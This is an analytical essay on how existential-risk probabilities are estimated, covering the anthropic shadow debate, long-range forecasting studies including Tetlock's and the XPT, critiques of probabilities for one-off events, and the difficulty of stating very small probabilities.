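NASA's staff could count the lost shuttles because they were not aboard, but nobody can look back on human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that the record of natural disasters is distorted because observers can only look back on a past that allowed them to exist. They call the hidden part of the record the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest example is a supervolcano like Toba, which erupted in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago and may have reduced the human population to about 1,000. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one, then out of 200 planets like Earth, about 100 have an eruption, and people survive on 10 of them. The other 100 have none. So 110 planets still have people, and only 10 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past.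 The true chance, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

In general, if P is the chance of the event and Q is the chance of surviving it, the true chance exceeds the share of surviving planets that have had one by a factor of

(1 − P + PQ) / Q

As Q approaches zero, this factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in history-based probability estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

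The argument covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby stellar explosions and very strong solar flares, insofar as scientists estimate their frequency from traces on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth avoids the problem. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a black hole will hit Earth from what they know of the stars in our part of the galaxy, which people would see whether or not Earth had been lucky. Craters on the Moon are also evidence of past impacts, but researchers can't yet date many of them precisely, and most of the large ones formed in an unusual period about four billion years ago.

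The argument also applies to particle colliders. In 1983 Hut and Rees argued that colliders could not trigger a collapse of the quantum vacuum, a hypothetical event that would destroy Earth, because cosmic rays had been striking Earth and the Moon at far higher energies for 4.5 billion years without harm. Ćirković and colleagues reject this reasoning because nobody would be here to observe the outcome if Earth had been destroyed. They prefer Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 method, which uses the date of Earth's formation. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster came. Earth formed fairly late, which suggests that they are rare.

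### Jack, Jill and the coin

The argument has had critics since at least 2022, the date of a post titled "Against Anthropic Shadow" that is listed on the EA Forum's page on *anthropic shadow*. The most thorough reply is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* by the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), which argues that people can take the historical record at face value.

Thomas accepts that survivors tend to see fewer eruptions than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and Ćirković and colleagues leave this out. He argues that the two effects cancel. An example, which is not in his paper, shows how. Suppose Jack lives on Earth after 11 periods of a million years each and finds traces of one eruption, which people survived. As before, the chance of surviving an eruption is 10%. Jack compares two possible eruption rates per period, 50% and 1 in 11.

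1. Life has a 0.14% chance of lasting 11 periods if the rate is 50%, and a 39% chance if the rate is 1 in 11. Survival favours the low rate by 281 to 1.
2. Among planets where life survives, 39% have exactly one eruption if the rate is 50%, and 10% do if the rate is 1 in 11. Finding one eruption therefore favours the high rate by 3.9 to 1.
3. Together, the evidence favours 1 in 11, the frequency that Jack observed, by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

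Ćirković and colleagues consider only the second step. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake of a doctor who reads a test result without asking how common the disease is. The algebra shows why the cancellation is exact. If an eruption has chance p per period and people survive each one with chance q, the probability of k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is

[n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × qᵏ

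The part before qᵏ is the usual formula for the chance of k heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with chance p. The factor qᵏ does not contain p, so once Jack knows how many eruptions there were, he learns nothing more about how often eruptions happen from the fact that people survived them all.

But Jack could not have found a fatal eruption, whereas a person tossing a coin can see either side. Thomas tests whether this matters by imagining Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars, where there are no eruptions. She could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. She learns instead that there was one eruption and that life survived it, so she should estimate the rate just as she would for a coin. Jack has the same information, except that he also knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change his estimate.

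Thomas also explains why the shadow argument seems convincing. A person who fishes with a net that has six-inch holes learns nothing about small fish from catching only large ones, and Jack's position looks similar. Or suppose that a researcher seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, since the researcher would have found ten living centenarians in any case. If the researcher had instead picked ten people at random in their youth and all ten had reached 100, that would be good evidence. Thomas claims that Jack's evidence is more like this random sample.

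His reply assumes that anyone who knows the chance of an event should expect it with that probability, even if the event affects how many people will ever live. He expects others to dispute this. Some philosophers begin instead from an imagined person who does not yet know which of all the people in the world he is. If he thinks that a world with 10 people and a world with 100 are equally likely, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being a particular person in the smaller world and a 1 in 100 chance in the larger one, so finding out that he is that person favours the smaller world by about 10 to 1. Fatal eruptions leave fewer people, so this reasoning can raise the estimated rate of eruptions. One way to cancel the effect is to treat one's own existence as evidence that there are many people. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule about chances and not to worry about what someone so ignorant should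 believe. On either view, Jill would face the same question as Jack, because the number of people on Earth depends on eruptions whether the observer lives there or on Mars.

### Which estimates depend on the answer

The dispute matters most for natural events that almost nobody would survive. In the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, the correction factor is at most 1/Q, where Q is the probability that humanity survives the event. If Q is 90%, the true frequency is at most 11% higher than the recorded one, even if their argument is right. For most disasters that would kill a tenth of humanity, the correction would be smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in geological data.

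For catastrophes certain to cause extinction, the correction could remove the evidence altogether. Thomas describes a 2019 study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall that used the 200,000 years of human history. Taken at face value, that record favours an extinction rate of 1 in 100 million per year over one of 7 in 100,000 per year (about 0.7% per century) by a million to one. But they worried that a species may need a long time to develop before any of its members can study the past. If humans needed 190,000 years, only the last 10,000 would count as evidence, and the upper bound from the rule of three would rise from 0.15% to about 3% per century. If they needed the full 200,000, there would be no bound. Thomas replies that humanity also survived throughout that development, so all 200,000 years count as evidence.

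For vacuum collapse, the choice of method makes little difference. Tegmark and Bostrom's method, which is designed to avoid the shadow, implies with 95% confidence that it happens on average no more than once in 2.5 billion years. Thomas treats survival as ordinary evidence and gets once in 4.5 billion years.

Neither answer would help much in choosing between the XPT's two groups. They disagree mostly about dangers that people create, and Ćirković and colleagues note that ancient history is generally a poor guide to those. Even if Thomas is right and every safe year counts, the 81 years since 1945 favour a constant risk of 1% per century over 6% by a factor of only 1.04. Natural hazards have a much longer record, but it still covers only part of the question. As titotal points out, scientists can estimate how often an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth, but they have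 no data on whether people would manage to deflect the next one.

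## Does skill on ordinary questions carry over to rare and distant ones?

Humanity's survival so far can't show which of the XPT's two groups is right, so it matters whether people who are accurate on ordinary questions are also accurate on rare events decades away. Nobody can test this for extinction, but two studies come close. One scored forecasts made up to 25 years ahead. The other checked whether the XPT participants who did best on early questions held different views about long-run risk.

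### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

Researchers have few 25-year forecasts to study because each takes 25 years to score. In 1988 and 1997, while collecting shorter forecasts for the project behind his book *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock also asked a few participants to forecast further ahead. The last of the 25-year questions settled in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues then scored them.

The main questions concerned nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries. Forecasters estimated the chance that each country on a list would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Thirteen people answered in 1988, including four proliferation experts, and 34 answered in 1997, including eleven. People counted as experts if they said they had worked or written on the subject. The 1997 group also judged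 40 possible border changes and secessions, a topic on which nine of them counted as experts.

The researchers filtered their questions for difficulty, as IARPA did in the later tournaments, and their filter also left out tail questions. They asked only about things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years, and they listed only countries with a current or past weapons programme or an obvious capacity to start one.

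Three countries on the lists tested nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. The table splits the Brier scores, averaged over all three time spans, into Murphy's components.

| | Proliferation, experts | Proliferation, non-experts | Borders, experts | Borders, non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Calibration error | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
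| Resolution | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Uncertainty | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.128 | 0.128 |

On proliferation, the experts and non-experts were almost equally well calibrated, so checking calibration alone would not have shown the experts' advantage. Their resolution was twice as high because they knew which countries to worry about. Looking 25 years ahead, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9% to the others, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

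The experts also beat two simple rules. One always forecasts no change and scored 0.08. The other always forecasts the base rate for the period, which no one could have known in advance, and scored 0.07. At five years, however, the experts only tied with the no-change rule, and the non-experts did slightly worse. So few countries change status in five years that a skilled forecaster has little room to improve on that rule.

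Border changes were harder for everyone to forecast, and the experts had no advantage. Errors grew with time about 2.5 times as fast as they did for proliferation. Tetlock and colleagues fitted curves to the scores and extended them, and shortly after the 50-year mark the projected forecasts of border changes were no better than always saying 50%. They suggest that scientists understand the engineering principles behind building a bomb much better than the causes of secession. They also considered haste as an explanation, since forecasters spent about a minute on each country, but rushing should have hurt both kinds of expert.

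The proliferation result is encouraging, but it depends on three countries. The significance test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and time span as separate cases, and only ten of those are events, five of them Pakistan. A single pair of decisions in South Asia in 1998 thus accounts for most of the events. However, the experts' advantage persisted when the researchers changed some of the assumed outcomes. It grew slightly when they scored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, and shrank a little when they also added Iraq, Libya and Saudi Arabia.

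The study also provides little evidence about very small probabilities. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers told them to answer zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%, so a forecaster who believed 4% gave the same answer as one who believed one in a million. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero.

The study compared specialists with educated generalists, so it tested whether knowledge of a subject helps at long range. It did not compare people with good and poor short-range records, so it leaves open whether general forecasting skill like the superforecasters' helps. The specialists did better on proliferation, which slightly supports those who side with the XPT's domain experts. But those experts gave higher estimates of risk than the superforecasters, whereas the proliferation experts were less prone than the generalists to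 overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons.

Skill might carry over to distant questions through consistent reasoning about time. If the chance of an event is 10% in each five-year period and the periods are independent, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Tetlock and colleagues compared people's longer forecasts with the figures implied by their own five-year forecasts. People who started at 10% or higher mostly raised their estimates too little. The researchers present the proliferation experts as the most consistent, but they found no significant effect of expertise on consistency in their regression, so the evidence for this mechanism is weak.

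### A nuclear war that did not happen

In 1997 Tetlock also asked for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Of all the questions in the study, this is the most like a question about existential risk, because nobody had used one in war since 1945. The averages were as follows:

| Time span from 1997 | Proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
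| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war occurred, so the experts, who gave lower probabilities, got a better Brier score than the non-experts, 0.01 against 0.06 over the first two time spans. But this outcome is only weak evidence that the experts' estimates were better, because 25 years without a nuclear war had an 89% chance on their average estimate and an 82% chance on the non-experts', a likelihood ratio of only 1.09.

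Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for two imaginary histories. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts would have scored 0.85 and the non-experts 0.73, reversing the ranking. A war between 2007 and 2022 would also have put the non-experts ahead, with 0.37 against the experts' 0.40. The log score gives the same reversals with wider gaps, with the experts at 3.21 and the non-experts at 2.63 for the early war, and 1.45 and 1.29 for the later one.

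The researchers describe this reversal as a logical truth. If the forecasters with the best record also give a disaster the lowest probability, their scores will suffer the most when it happens. Top forecasters, they write, are "one ill-timed nuclear war from being knocked off their pedestal". A catastrophe would likewise lower the XPT superforecasters' scores more than those of the domain experts.

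A reversal in an imaginary history shows how much of the experts' lead depended on a single outcome that could have gone the other way, but it does not show that they were wrong in real history. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of 25 quiet years would still have been 28%. Tetlock and colleagues say we will never know whether the risk was that high or a billion times smaller.

The experts' record is little help here, even to someone who trusts it completely, because the two groups gave almost the same answers for 50 and 100 years. The strongest influence on these long-range answers appears to have been a general opinion about nuclear deterrence. Forecasters who thought it was fragile saw more risk, and the correlation rose from 0.55 for the 10-year forecasts to 0.77 for the 100-year ones. Estimates of proliferation, on which the experts had shown skill, were almost uncorrelated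 with estimates of nuclear war. With only 34 forecasters these figures are rough, but they fit the idea that people rely more on their general outlook as a question moves further from what they know.

### The first 38 questions of the XPT

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, tests the link between ordinary accuracy and estimates of extinction risk more directly. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had settled. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI.

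Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The difference between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score was 1.82 standard deviations worse than the median participant's, or at about the third percentile.

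But individual participants did not beat either a rule that always forecast no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and none that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not occur, or things that change slowly. The no-change rule was also hard to beat over such a short period in Tetlock's long-range study.

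The scores are equal even though the errors went in opposite directions. Participants had forecast how well AI systems would do on three sets of test problems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). They had also forecast when an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. One did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes and the likelihood ratio between the groups.

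| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The four outcomes are not independent, because they all depend on how fast the same kind of AI system improved. If they were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favor of the experts. If they count as one outcome, the evidence is closer to 3 to 1.

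The superforecasters did better than the experts on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. On these figures, the experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on the AI questions and hurt them on the climate ones. The mix of AI and climate questions in a tournament would therefore affect which group did better.

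The report's most relevant result for extinction compares participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risk by 2100. The institute divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' median estimates. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. By contrast, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters who were best at predicting other forecasters' answers put the risk of extinction at 0.4%, while those who were worst at it put the risk at 7%.

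### Why 38 questions could miss a real link

Thirty-eight questions measure a person's skill poorly, and a poor measurement weakens any correlation that involves it. Suppose that differences in skill explain 1% of the variation in people's scores on a single question, and luck explains the rest. This figure is an assumption for illustration. The share that skill explains in an average over N questions is then

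0.01N / (1 + 0.01(N − 1))

With 38 questions, that is about 28%. If the true correlation between skill and a person's estimate of extinction risk were 0.3, the expected correlation in the data would be about 0.3 × √0.28, or 0.16. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation beyond ±0.15 among 169 people about 5% of the time. So a study of this size would have only about an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3. With 400 questions, the expected correlation would be 0.27 and the chance of detecting it about 94%.

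The true position is probably worse than that calculation suggests. Each participant received a random subset of the nearer-term questions, so many records probably contained fewer than 38 questions. The outcomes of several questions, such as those about AI, shared a cause, and the questions about unlikely events barely distinguished between forecasters. The study also excluded most poor forecasters by design, which left less variation in skill for anything to correlate with.

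If the most accurate participants had given lower estimates of extinction risk, that would have shown which estimate accurate people prefer, but it would not have shown that their accuracy extends to questions about extinction. The null result removes one argument for the superforecasters' 1%, that the better forecasters within the tournament favoured lower numbers, but it does not show that skill fails to carry over.

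The next set of XPT questions settles in 2030. Some are closer to the main disagreement, such as whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Another is about nuclear weapons causing significant casualties. By 2030 researchers should also be able to check whether people who forecast well over three years also forecast well over eight, which would be a first step towards an answer for longer periods.

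### What reviews of long-range forecasting add

Other research does little to settle the question. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, summarises a review in which Luke Muehlhauser found no good data on long-range forecasters and could not determine whether people who forecast well over short periods can do so over long ones. Dickens also cites an analysis by the blogger niplav, in which Metaculus forecasts were less accurate over longer time spans. In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, accuracy declined as forecasts extended from one to five years, for specialists and generalists alike, at rates that varied by region and topic.

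Skill can persist even as accuracy declines. The proliferation experts' average Brier score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but the non-experts' worsened from 0.03 to 0.08, so the gap between them widened. The inference from track records depends on whether forecasters keep their ranking, and the reviews that Dickens cites do not establish whether they do.

Dickens, who trusts Metaculus on elections, found its forecasts of extinction hard to reconcile. Its most active extinction question gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100. A separate series of questions implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of people would die by 2100 under the site's "community prediction", and 3.7% under its other method of combining forecasts. A commenter replied that extinction is a different outcome from the death of more than 95% of people, because people could survive in small numbers. This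 explains why the first figure is lower than the others, but not why two summaries of the same users' forecasts differ by a factor of three. The site's success on elections does not show which summary to believe.

### Events unlike any before

Some critics think that no amount of this kind of data would help, because extinction differs too much from the events used to judge forecasters' accuracy. Their argument depends on the idea of a reference class, the set of past events that a forecaster treats as comparable to the one in question. For a driver's risk of an accident, the reference class might be accidents among other drivers in the same city.

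Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, describe a spectrum in how well past events guide forecasts. Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. Insurers who choose different sets of drivers for comparison might get estimates that differ by about 20%, which is good enough for their business. Choosing comparable events is harder in geopolitics, but forecasters can still do it. Narayanan and Kapoor quote Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the eurozone. No country had done so before, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

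Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no useful precedent. They say that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, which people have suggested as comparisons, don't bear on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Asteroid risk can be estimated, they say, because scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extend the pattern to large ones. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither past cases nor a theory to work from. Their estimates vary widely as a result, and even among the XPT's AI experts the middle half ran from 0.25% to 12%.

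Anyone judging the forecaster faces the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a person with an excellent record of forecasting elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would take the record as a reason to believe this, because the two subjects are too different. They also argue that exaggerating tail risks barely affects a forecaster's scores, but the difficulty of judging across subjects is a separate problem and would remain even if the scores were perfect.

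The alien example is persuasive partly because the forecaster offers no evidence for an absurd claim. The superforecasters wrote long explanations of their estimates, and 1% by 2100 is not absurd. A fairer version would have a good election forecaster study the evidence on alien life for months and conclude that the chance of a landing this century is one in a million. Most people would probably give that conclusion a little more weight than a stranger's guess. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can know how much more.

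The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Not Even Wrong* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It treats calibration as a property of a forecaster's whole policy for assigning probabilities. A superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person has given 17% to hundreds of other events, and about 17% of them happened. There are no comparable predictions for extinction, so the essay concludes that calibration on elections "tells us nothing" about an extinction estimate.

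According to the essay, a probability is useful if observations can correct it. John Graunt, a London merchant, calculated from parish records in 1662 that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If he had doubled the figure, the next year's records would have shown the error. No such records can show whether someone is wrong to raise an estimate of the probability of extinction from 5% to 7.5%.

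It also uses an argument from the philosopher Alan Hájek that the problem of choosing a reference class affects every view of probability, including the view that a probability is a degree of belief rather than a frequency. Before assigning a number to a one-off event, a person has to decide what kind of event it is, and different descriptions lead to different numbers. Extinction from AI might be classed as a new technology going wrong or as a transition without precedent, and there is no rule for choosing between them.

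The lack of a single correct reference class cannot by itself make an extinction estimate worthless. Forecasts of a Greek exit from the euro, a ceasefire or an impeachment have the same problem, and forecasters have good records on questions like those. They evidently manage to choose useful comparisons without a rule for doing so. The critics must also claim that every available comparison for extinction is a bad one, or that nobody gets the feedback needed to learn which are good.

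The long-range study is relevant to part of that further claim. The proliferation experts did well even though they got no feedback between 1997 and 2022 on the forecasts they had already made, so forecasters do not always need to correct course along the way. But they could reason from several earlier cases of countries building bombs. There were also many earlier cases of border changes, and expertise still added nothing there. The study therefore shows that someone who understands the causes can forecast a distant question well, and that having past cases does not guarantee such understanding. It does not test the claim about events with no past cases.

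### Numbers for one-off events

Scott Alexander had already defended such estimates in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. Much of his case is that a percentage is clearer than a word like "unlikely," which could describe people reaching Mars by 2050 or people reaching Pluto. He adds that readers can't always tell from a probability how much its author knows. A person should give a 50% chance of heads for a fair coin, and also for a coin with an unknown bias in an unknown direction.

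Alexander's most substantial argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters. If they put the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, he argues, that number has special properties, because their forecasts are well calibrated and an oil trader would do better relying on them than on random numbers. He thinks it natural to call this number the chance of the event, but if someone objects on philosophical grounds, he is happy to call it the "shmrobability" and use it in the same way. He then gives his own shmrobabilities, which are 17% for the impeachment, 66% for people on Mars before 2050 and 20% for AI destroying humanity before 2100.

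The problem is the step from the first of these to the last. Samotsvety's 17% is special because people have checked many similar numbers, but nobody has checked numbers like the 20%. Alexander acknowledges that people should hold estimates about AI more lightly than those about Mars or politics, though he thinks a probability is still the best way to express a lightly held view. He also points out that people have some relevant evidence, such as the fact that most technologies have not destroyed the world. He says this base rate is a poor guide because AI is more dangerous than many other technologies, but it is a reason to start with a low estimate.

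The Cosmos Institute replies to the "shmrobability" idea that if the number is a rough heuristic, people should stop multiplying it by the value of the future to decide how to spend money. If it is a serious input to policy, it has to meet the same standard as other serious inputs. This is a good objection to anyone who switches between the two uses. But a person can use a rough number consistently, for instance by checking whether a decision would change across the whole range from 1% to 6%. Neither study can settle this part of the dispute, because it concerns what a probability means and how people should act on it.

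The studies are relevant to how much weight the number deserves. Tetlock and colleagues, presenting the case of those who believe in long-range skill, argue that giving the best forecasters no weight implies certainty that some break with the past has made their skill irrelevant. That is a good objection to the word "nothing" in the Cosmos essay. But the XPT data don't show whether any such weight should raise or lower an estimate of long-run risk, because accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar estimates.

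### Short-run questions about AI

The most direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), came a month after their essay. Hickman worked at Metaculus and had previously worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. She accepts that many important risks lack clear reference classes, and cites the nuclear policy scholar James Acton. Acton compared forecasting nuclear use today, based on one war and several close calls, to forecasting the 2024 US election using only the results from before 1804. He still thinks the attempt is worthwhile because it makes people ask which events would raise the risk.

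Hickman uses Metaculus forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine to show what trying to forecast can achieve. Metaculus users put the probability at 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% by 11 February, while some published commentary still predicted that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of people combining scattered evidence, but the evidence arrived weekly and the question was settled within months, so it resembles the questions on which forecasters already have good records.

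Her more relevant proposal is to check who is consistently wrong about AI over short periods. If people are repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves, she suggests, we should trust them less when they call the dangers hype. The XPT figures are a test of this kind, and the domain experts did better on it, giving the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. The experts also gave the higher estimate of extinction from AI.

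How much this should change the extinction estimates depends on why the groups disagree. An estimate of extinction from AI combines the chance that people build very powerful systems by 2100 with the chance that such systems then kill everyone. Test scores are evidence about the first part. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the XPT participants' reasoning was especially speculative on the second part, where they relied on imagined scenarios rather than models. A forecaster could have underestimated how soon AI would succeed at the mathematics olympiad and still be right that powerful AI is unlikely to cause extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's later study of AI risk, as Hickman describes it, traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview, which test scores are unlikely to resolve.

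Hickman also recommends stating how an estimate would change after particular events. Her example shows how near-term forecasts can constrain an extinction estimate, though its numbers are inconsistent. She imagines a sceptic who puts extinction from AI at about one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand chance of extinction afterwards is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total estimate. If the first two numbers are kept, the attack could raise the estimate to one in 10,000 at most.

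So a forecaster who gives both kinds of number can turn out to be inconsistent long before 2100. This check does not depend on a reference class for extinction, but it can't be used to choose between two people who are each consistent. Hickman's other character, for example, is consistent in giving extinction a 10% chance and the cyberattack 80%, and in moving only to 10.2% on extinction if the attack happened.

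## Can people state very small probabilities accurately?

People have trouble telling very small numbers apart, so even someone with excellent judgment about extinction risk could state the wrong probability. In one survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the typical estimate of extinction risk fell by a factor of 750,000 when the researchers changed how they asked for it. Good calibration between 10% and 90% gives little protection against such errors, because they occur outside that range.

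### The scale near zero

On the log-odds scale, the range from 10% to 90% is 4.4 units long, while the range from 10% down to one in a million is 11.6 units long. A forecaster whose record contains only questions between 10% and 90% has therefore had no feedback on the longer range.

An error of two percentage points hardly matters at 50%, but it turns a chance of 1 in 10,000 into about 2%, which is 200 times too high. Karger suspects that most people do not know how to think about chances of 1% or less, because few things in a normal day are that rare.

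Some answer formats make small probabilities impossible to state. Tetlock's long-range study, for example, used steps of ten percentage points. The proliferation experts' average of 5% in 1997 for a nuclear war within ten years could therefore have come from about half of them saying 10% and the rest saying zero, even if none of them believed 5%. Finer steps can still be too coarse. If the XPT had asked for whole percentages, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI would have become zero.

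A forecasting site can also set a floor, the lowest probability it accepts, which protects users from the log score's infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of zero. But a floor of 0.1% would be 25 times the 0.004% that both XPT groups gave for extinction from non-human causes. With that floor, readers could not tell a user who believed 0.1% from one who believed one in a million. Before the XPT, Karger and colleagues warned that a tournament on existential risk would not collect the necessary data unless its questions let people express such distinctions reliably.

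### Random error

Suppose that people can state any number they like, and that their only fault is random error. Each person starts from the true probability, converts it to log-odds, and adds a random error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The average of many people's answers is then as follows:

| True probability | Average answer | Average answer divided by truth |
|---|---|---|
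| 50% | 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 20% | 2 |
| 1% | 4.4% | 4.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.64% | 6.4 |
| 0.01% | 0.072% | 7.2 |

Errors that cancel out at 50% can inflate the average estimate of a rare event. Suppose half of the people multiply the true odds by ten and the other half divide them by ten. If the true probability is 50%, they say 91% and 9%, which average to 50%. If it is 1 in 10,000, they say about 0.1% and 0.001%. The high answer is too high by 0.09 percentage points, but the low one is too low by only 0.009, because a probability can't fall below zero. The average is about five times the true probability.

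With the normally distributed error in the table, the average estimate of a very small probability is too high by a factor of e^(s²/2), where s is the standard deviation. For s = 2, that factor is 7.4. Most of the excess comes from a few people. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, only about one person in 100 says 1% or more, but those people account for more than a third of the average.

With random error this large, the average answer to a question with a true chance of 50% would still be 50%, but about a third of the individual answers would be below 12% or above 88%. Nobody who answered like that could be well calibrated, so a good forecaster must make smaller errors, at least in the middle of the scale. If the standard deviation were 0.5 everywhere, the average answer for a 1 in 10,000 event would be only 13% too high. This inflation therefore matters for good forecasters only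 if their errors grow as the probability approaches zero.

One reason to expect that is the lack of feedback. Another is that people often estimate an unlikely event by multiplying the chances of several steps, and titotal points out that a product of many uncertain numbers tends to spread over many orders of magnitude. Suppose an event requires four steps, each with a 10% chance, and a forecaster's error on each step has a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, so a typical answer for one step is between 6% and 15%. If the four errors are independent, the average estimate for the event is 1.4 times the true probability. If the errors all come from the same source, such as a gloomy outlook, it is four times the true probability. Participants in the XPT who saw more risk in one area also tended to see more in the others, which gives some reason to worry about shared errors.

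### Means and medians

Adding more people to a group removes this bias from the median, because as many people err upwards as downwards in log-odds, but it does not remove it from the mean. According to Bridget Williams, in a post written with FRI, the XPT had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds, the median of 89 people would typically miss a small probability by about 30%, and the median of the 29 AI experts by about 60%. These errors are small compared with the eightfold gap between the two groups on extinction from AI. The XPT's headline figures are medians, so a few extreme answers cannot explain why they are so high.

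The mean is sometimes a better summary than the median. Suppose that nine people put an event at 1 in 10,000 and the tenth says 10%. The median is 0.01% and the mean is about 1%. If all ten had the same information and the tenth made a large error, the median is better. If one of the ten is right and nobody knows which, the mean is the correct probability, because there is a one in ten chance that the tenth person is right. The two figures differ by a factor of about 100, and choosing between them requires judging whether people disagree because some were careless or because some know more.

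Taking the median of a group's estimates doesn't correct an error that most of the group shares. titotal gives the example of Ed, who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and has to state the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that there won't be one, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, which makes Ed's answer about 700 times too high. If most people in a group reason as Ed does, the group's median will be as wrong as his answer.

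### Percentages and odds

The survey that produced the factor of 750,000 accompanied the XPT. FRI asked 912 college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US and recruited through the website Prolific, a subset of the tournament's questions. Their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI, both between the superforecasters' figures and the experts'. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says he first wondered whether he had learned anything by asking the specialists.

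FRI then asked the same people again. This time it showed them the probabilities of some rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1-in-X chance" instead of percentages.

| Outcome by 2100 | Asked for a percentage | Asked for odds, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

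In a world of 8 billion people, the first median answer for all causes implies 400 million expected deaths, and the second implies about 530. Because these are medians, random error around a stable belief cannot explain the difference. Most respondents must have changed their answers greatly.

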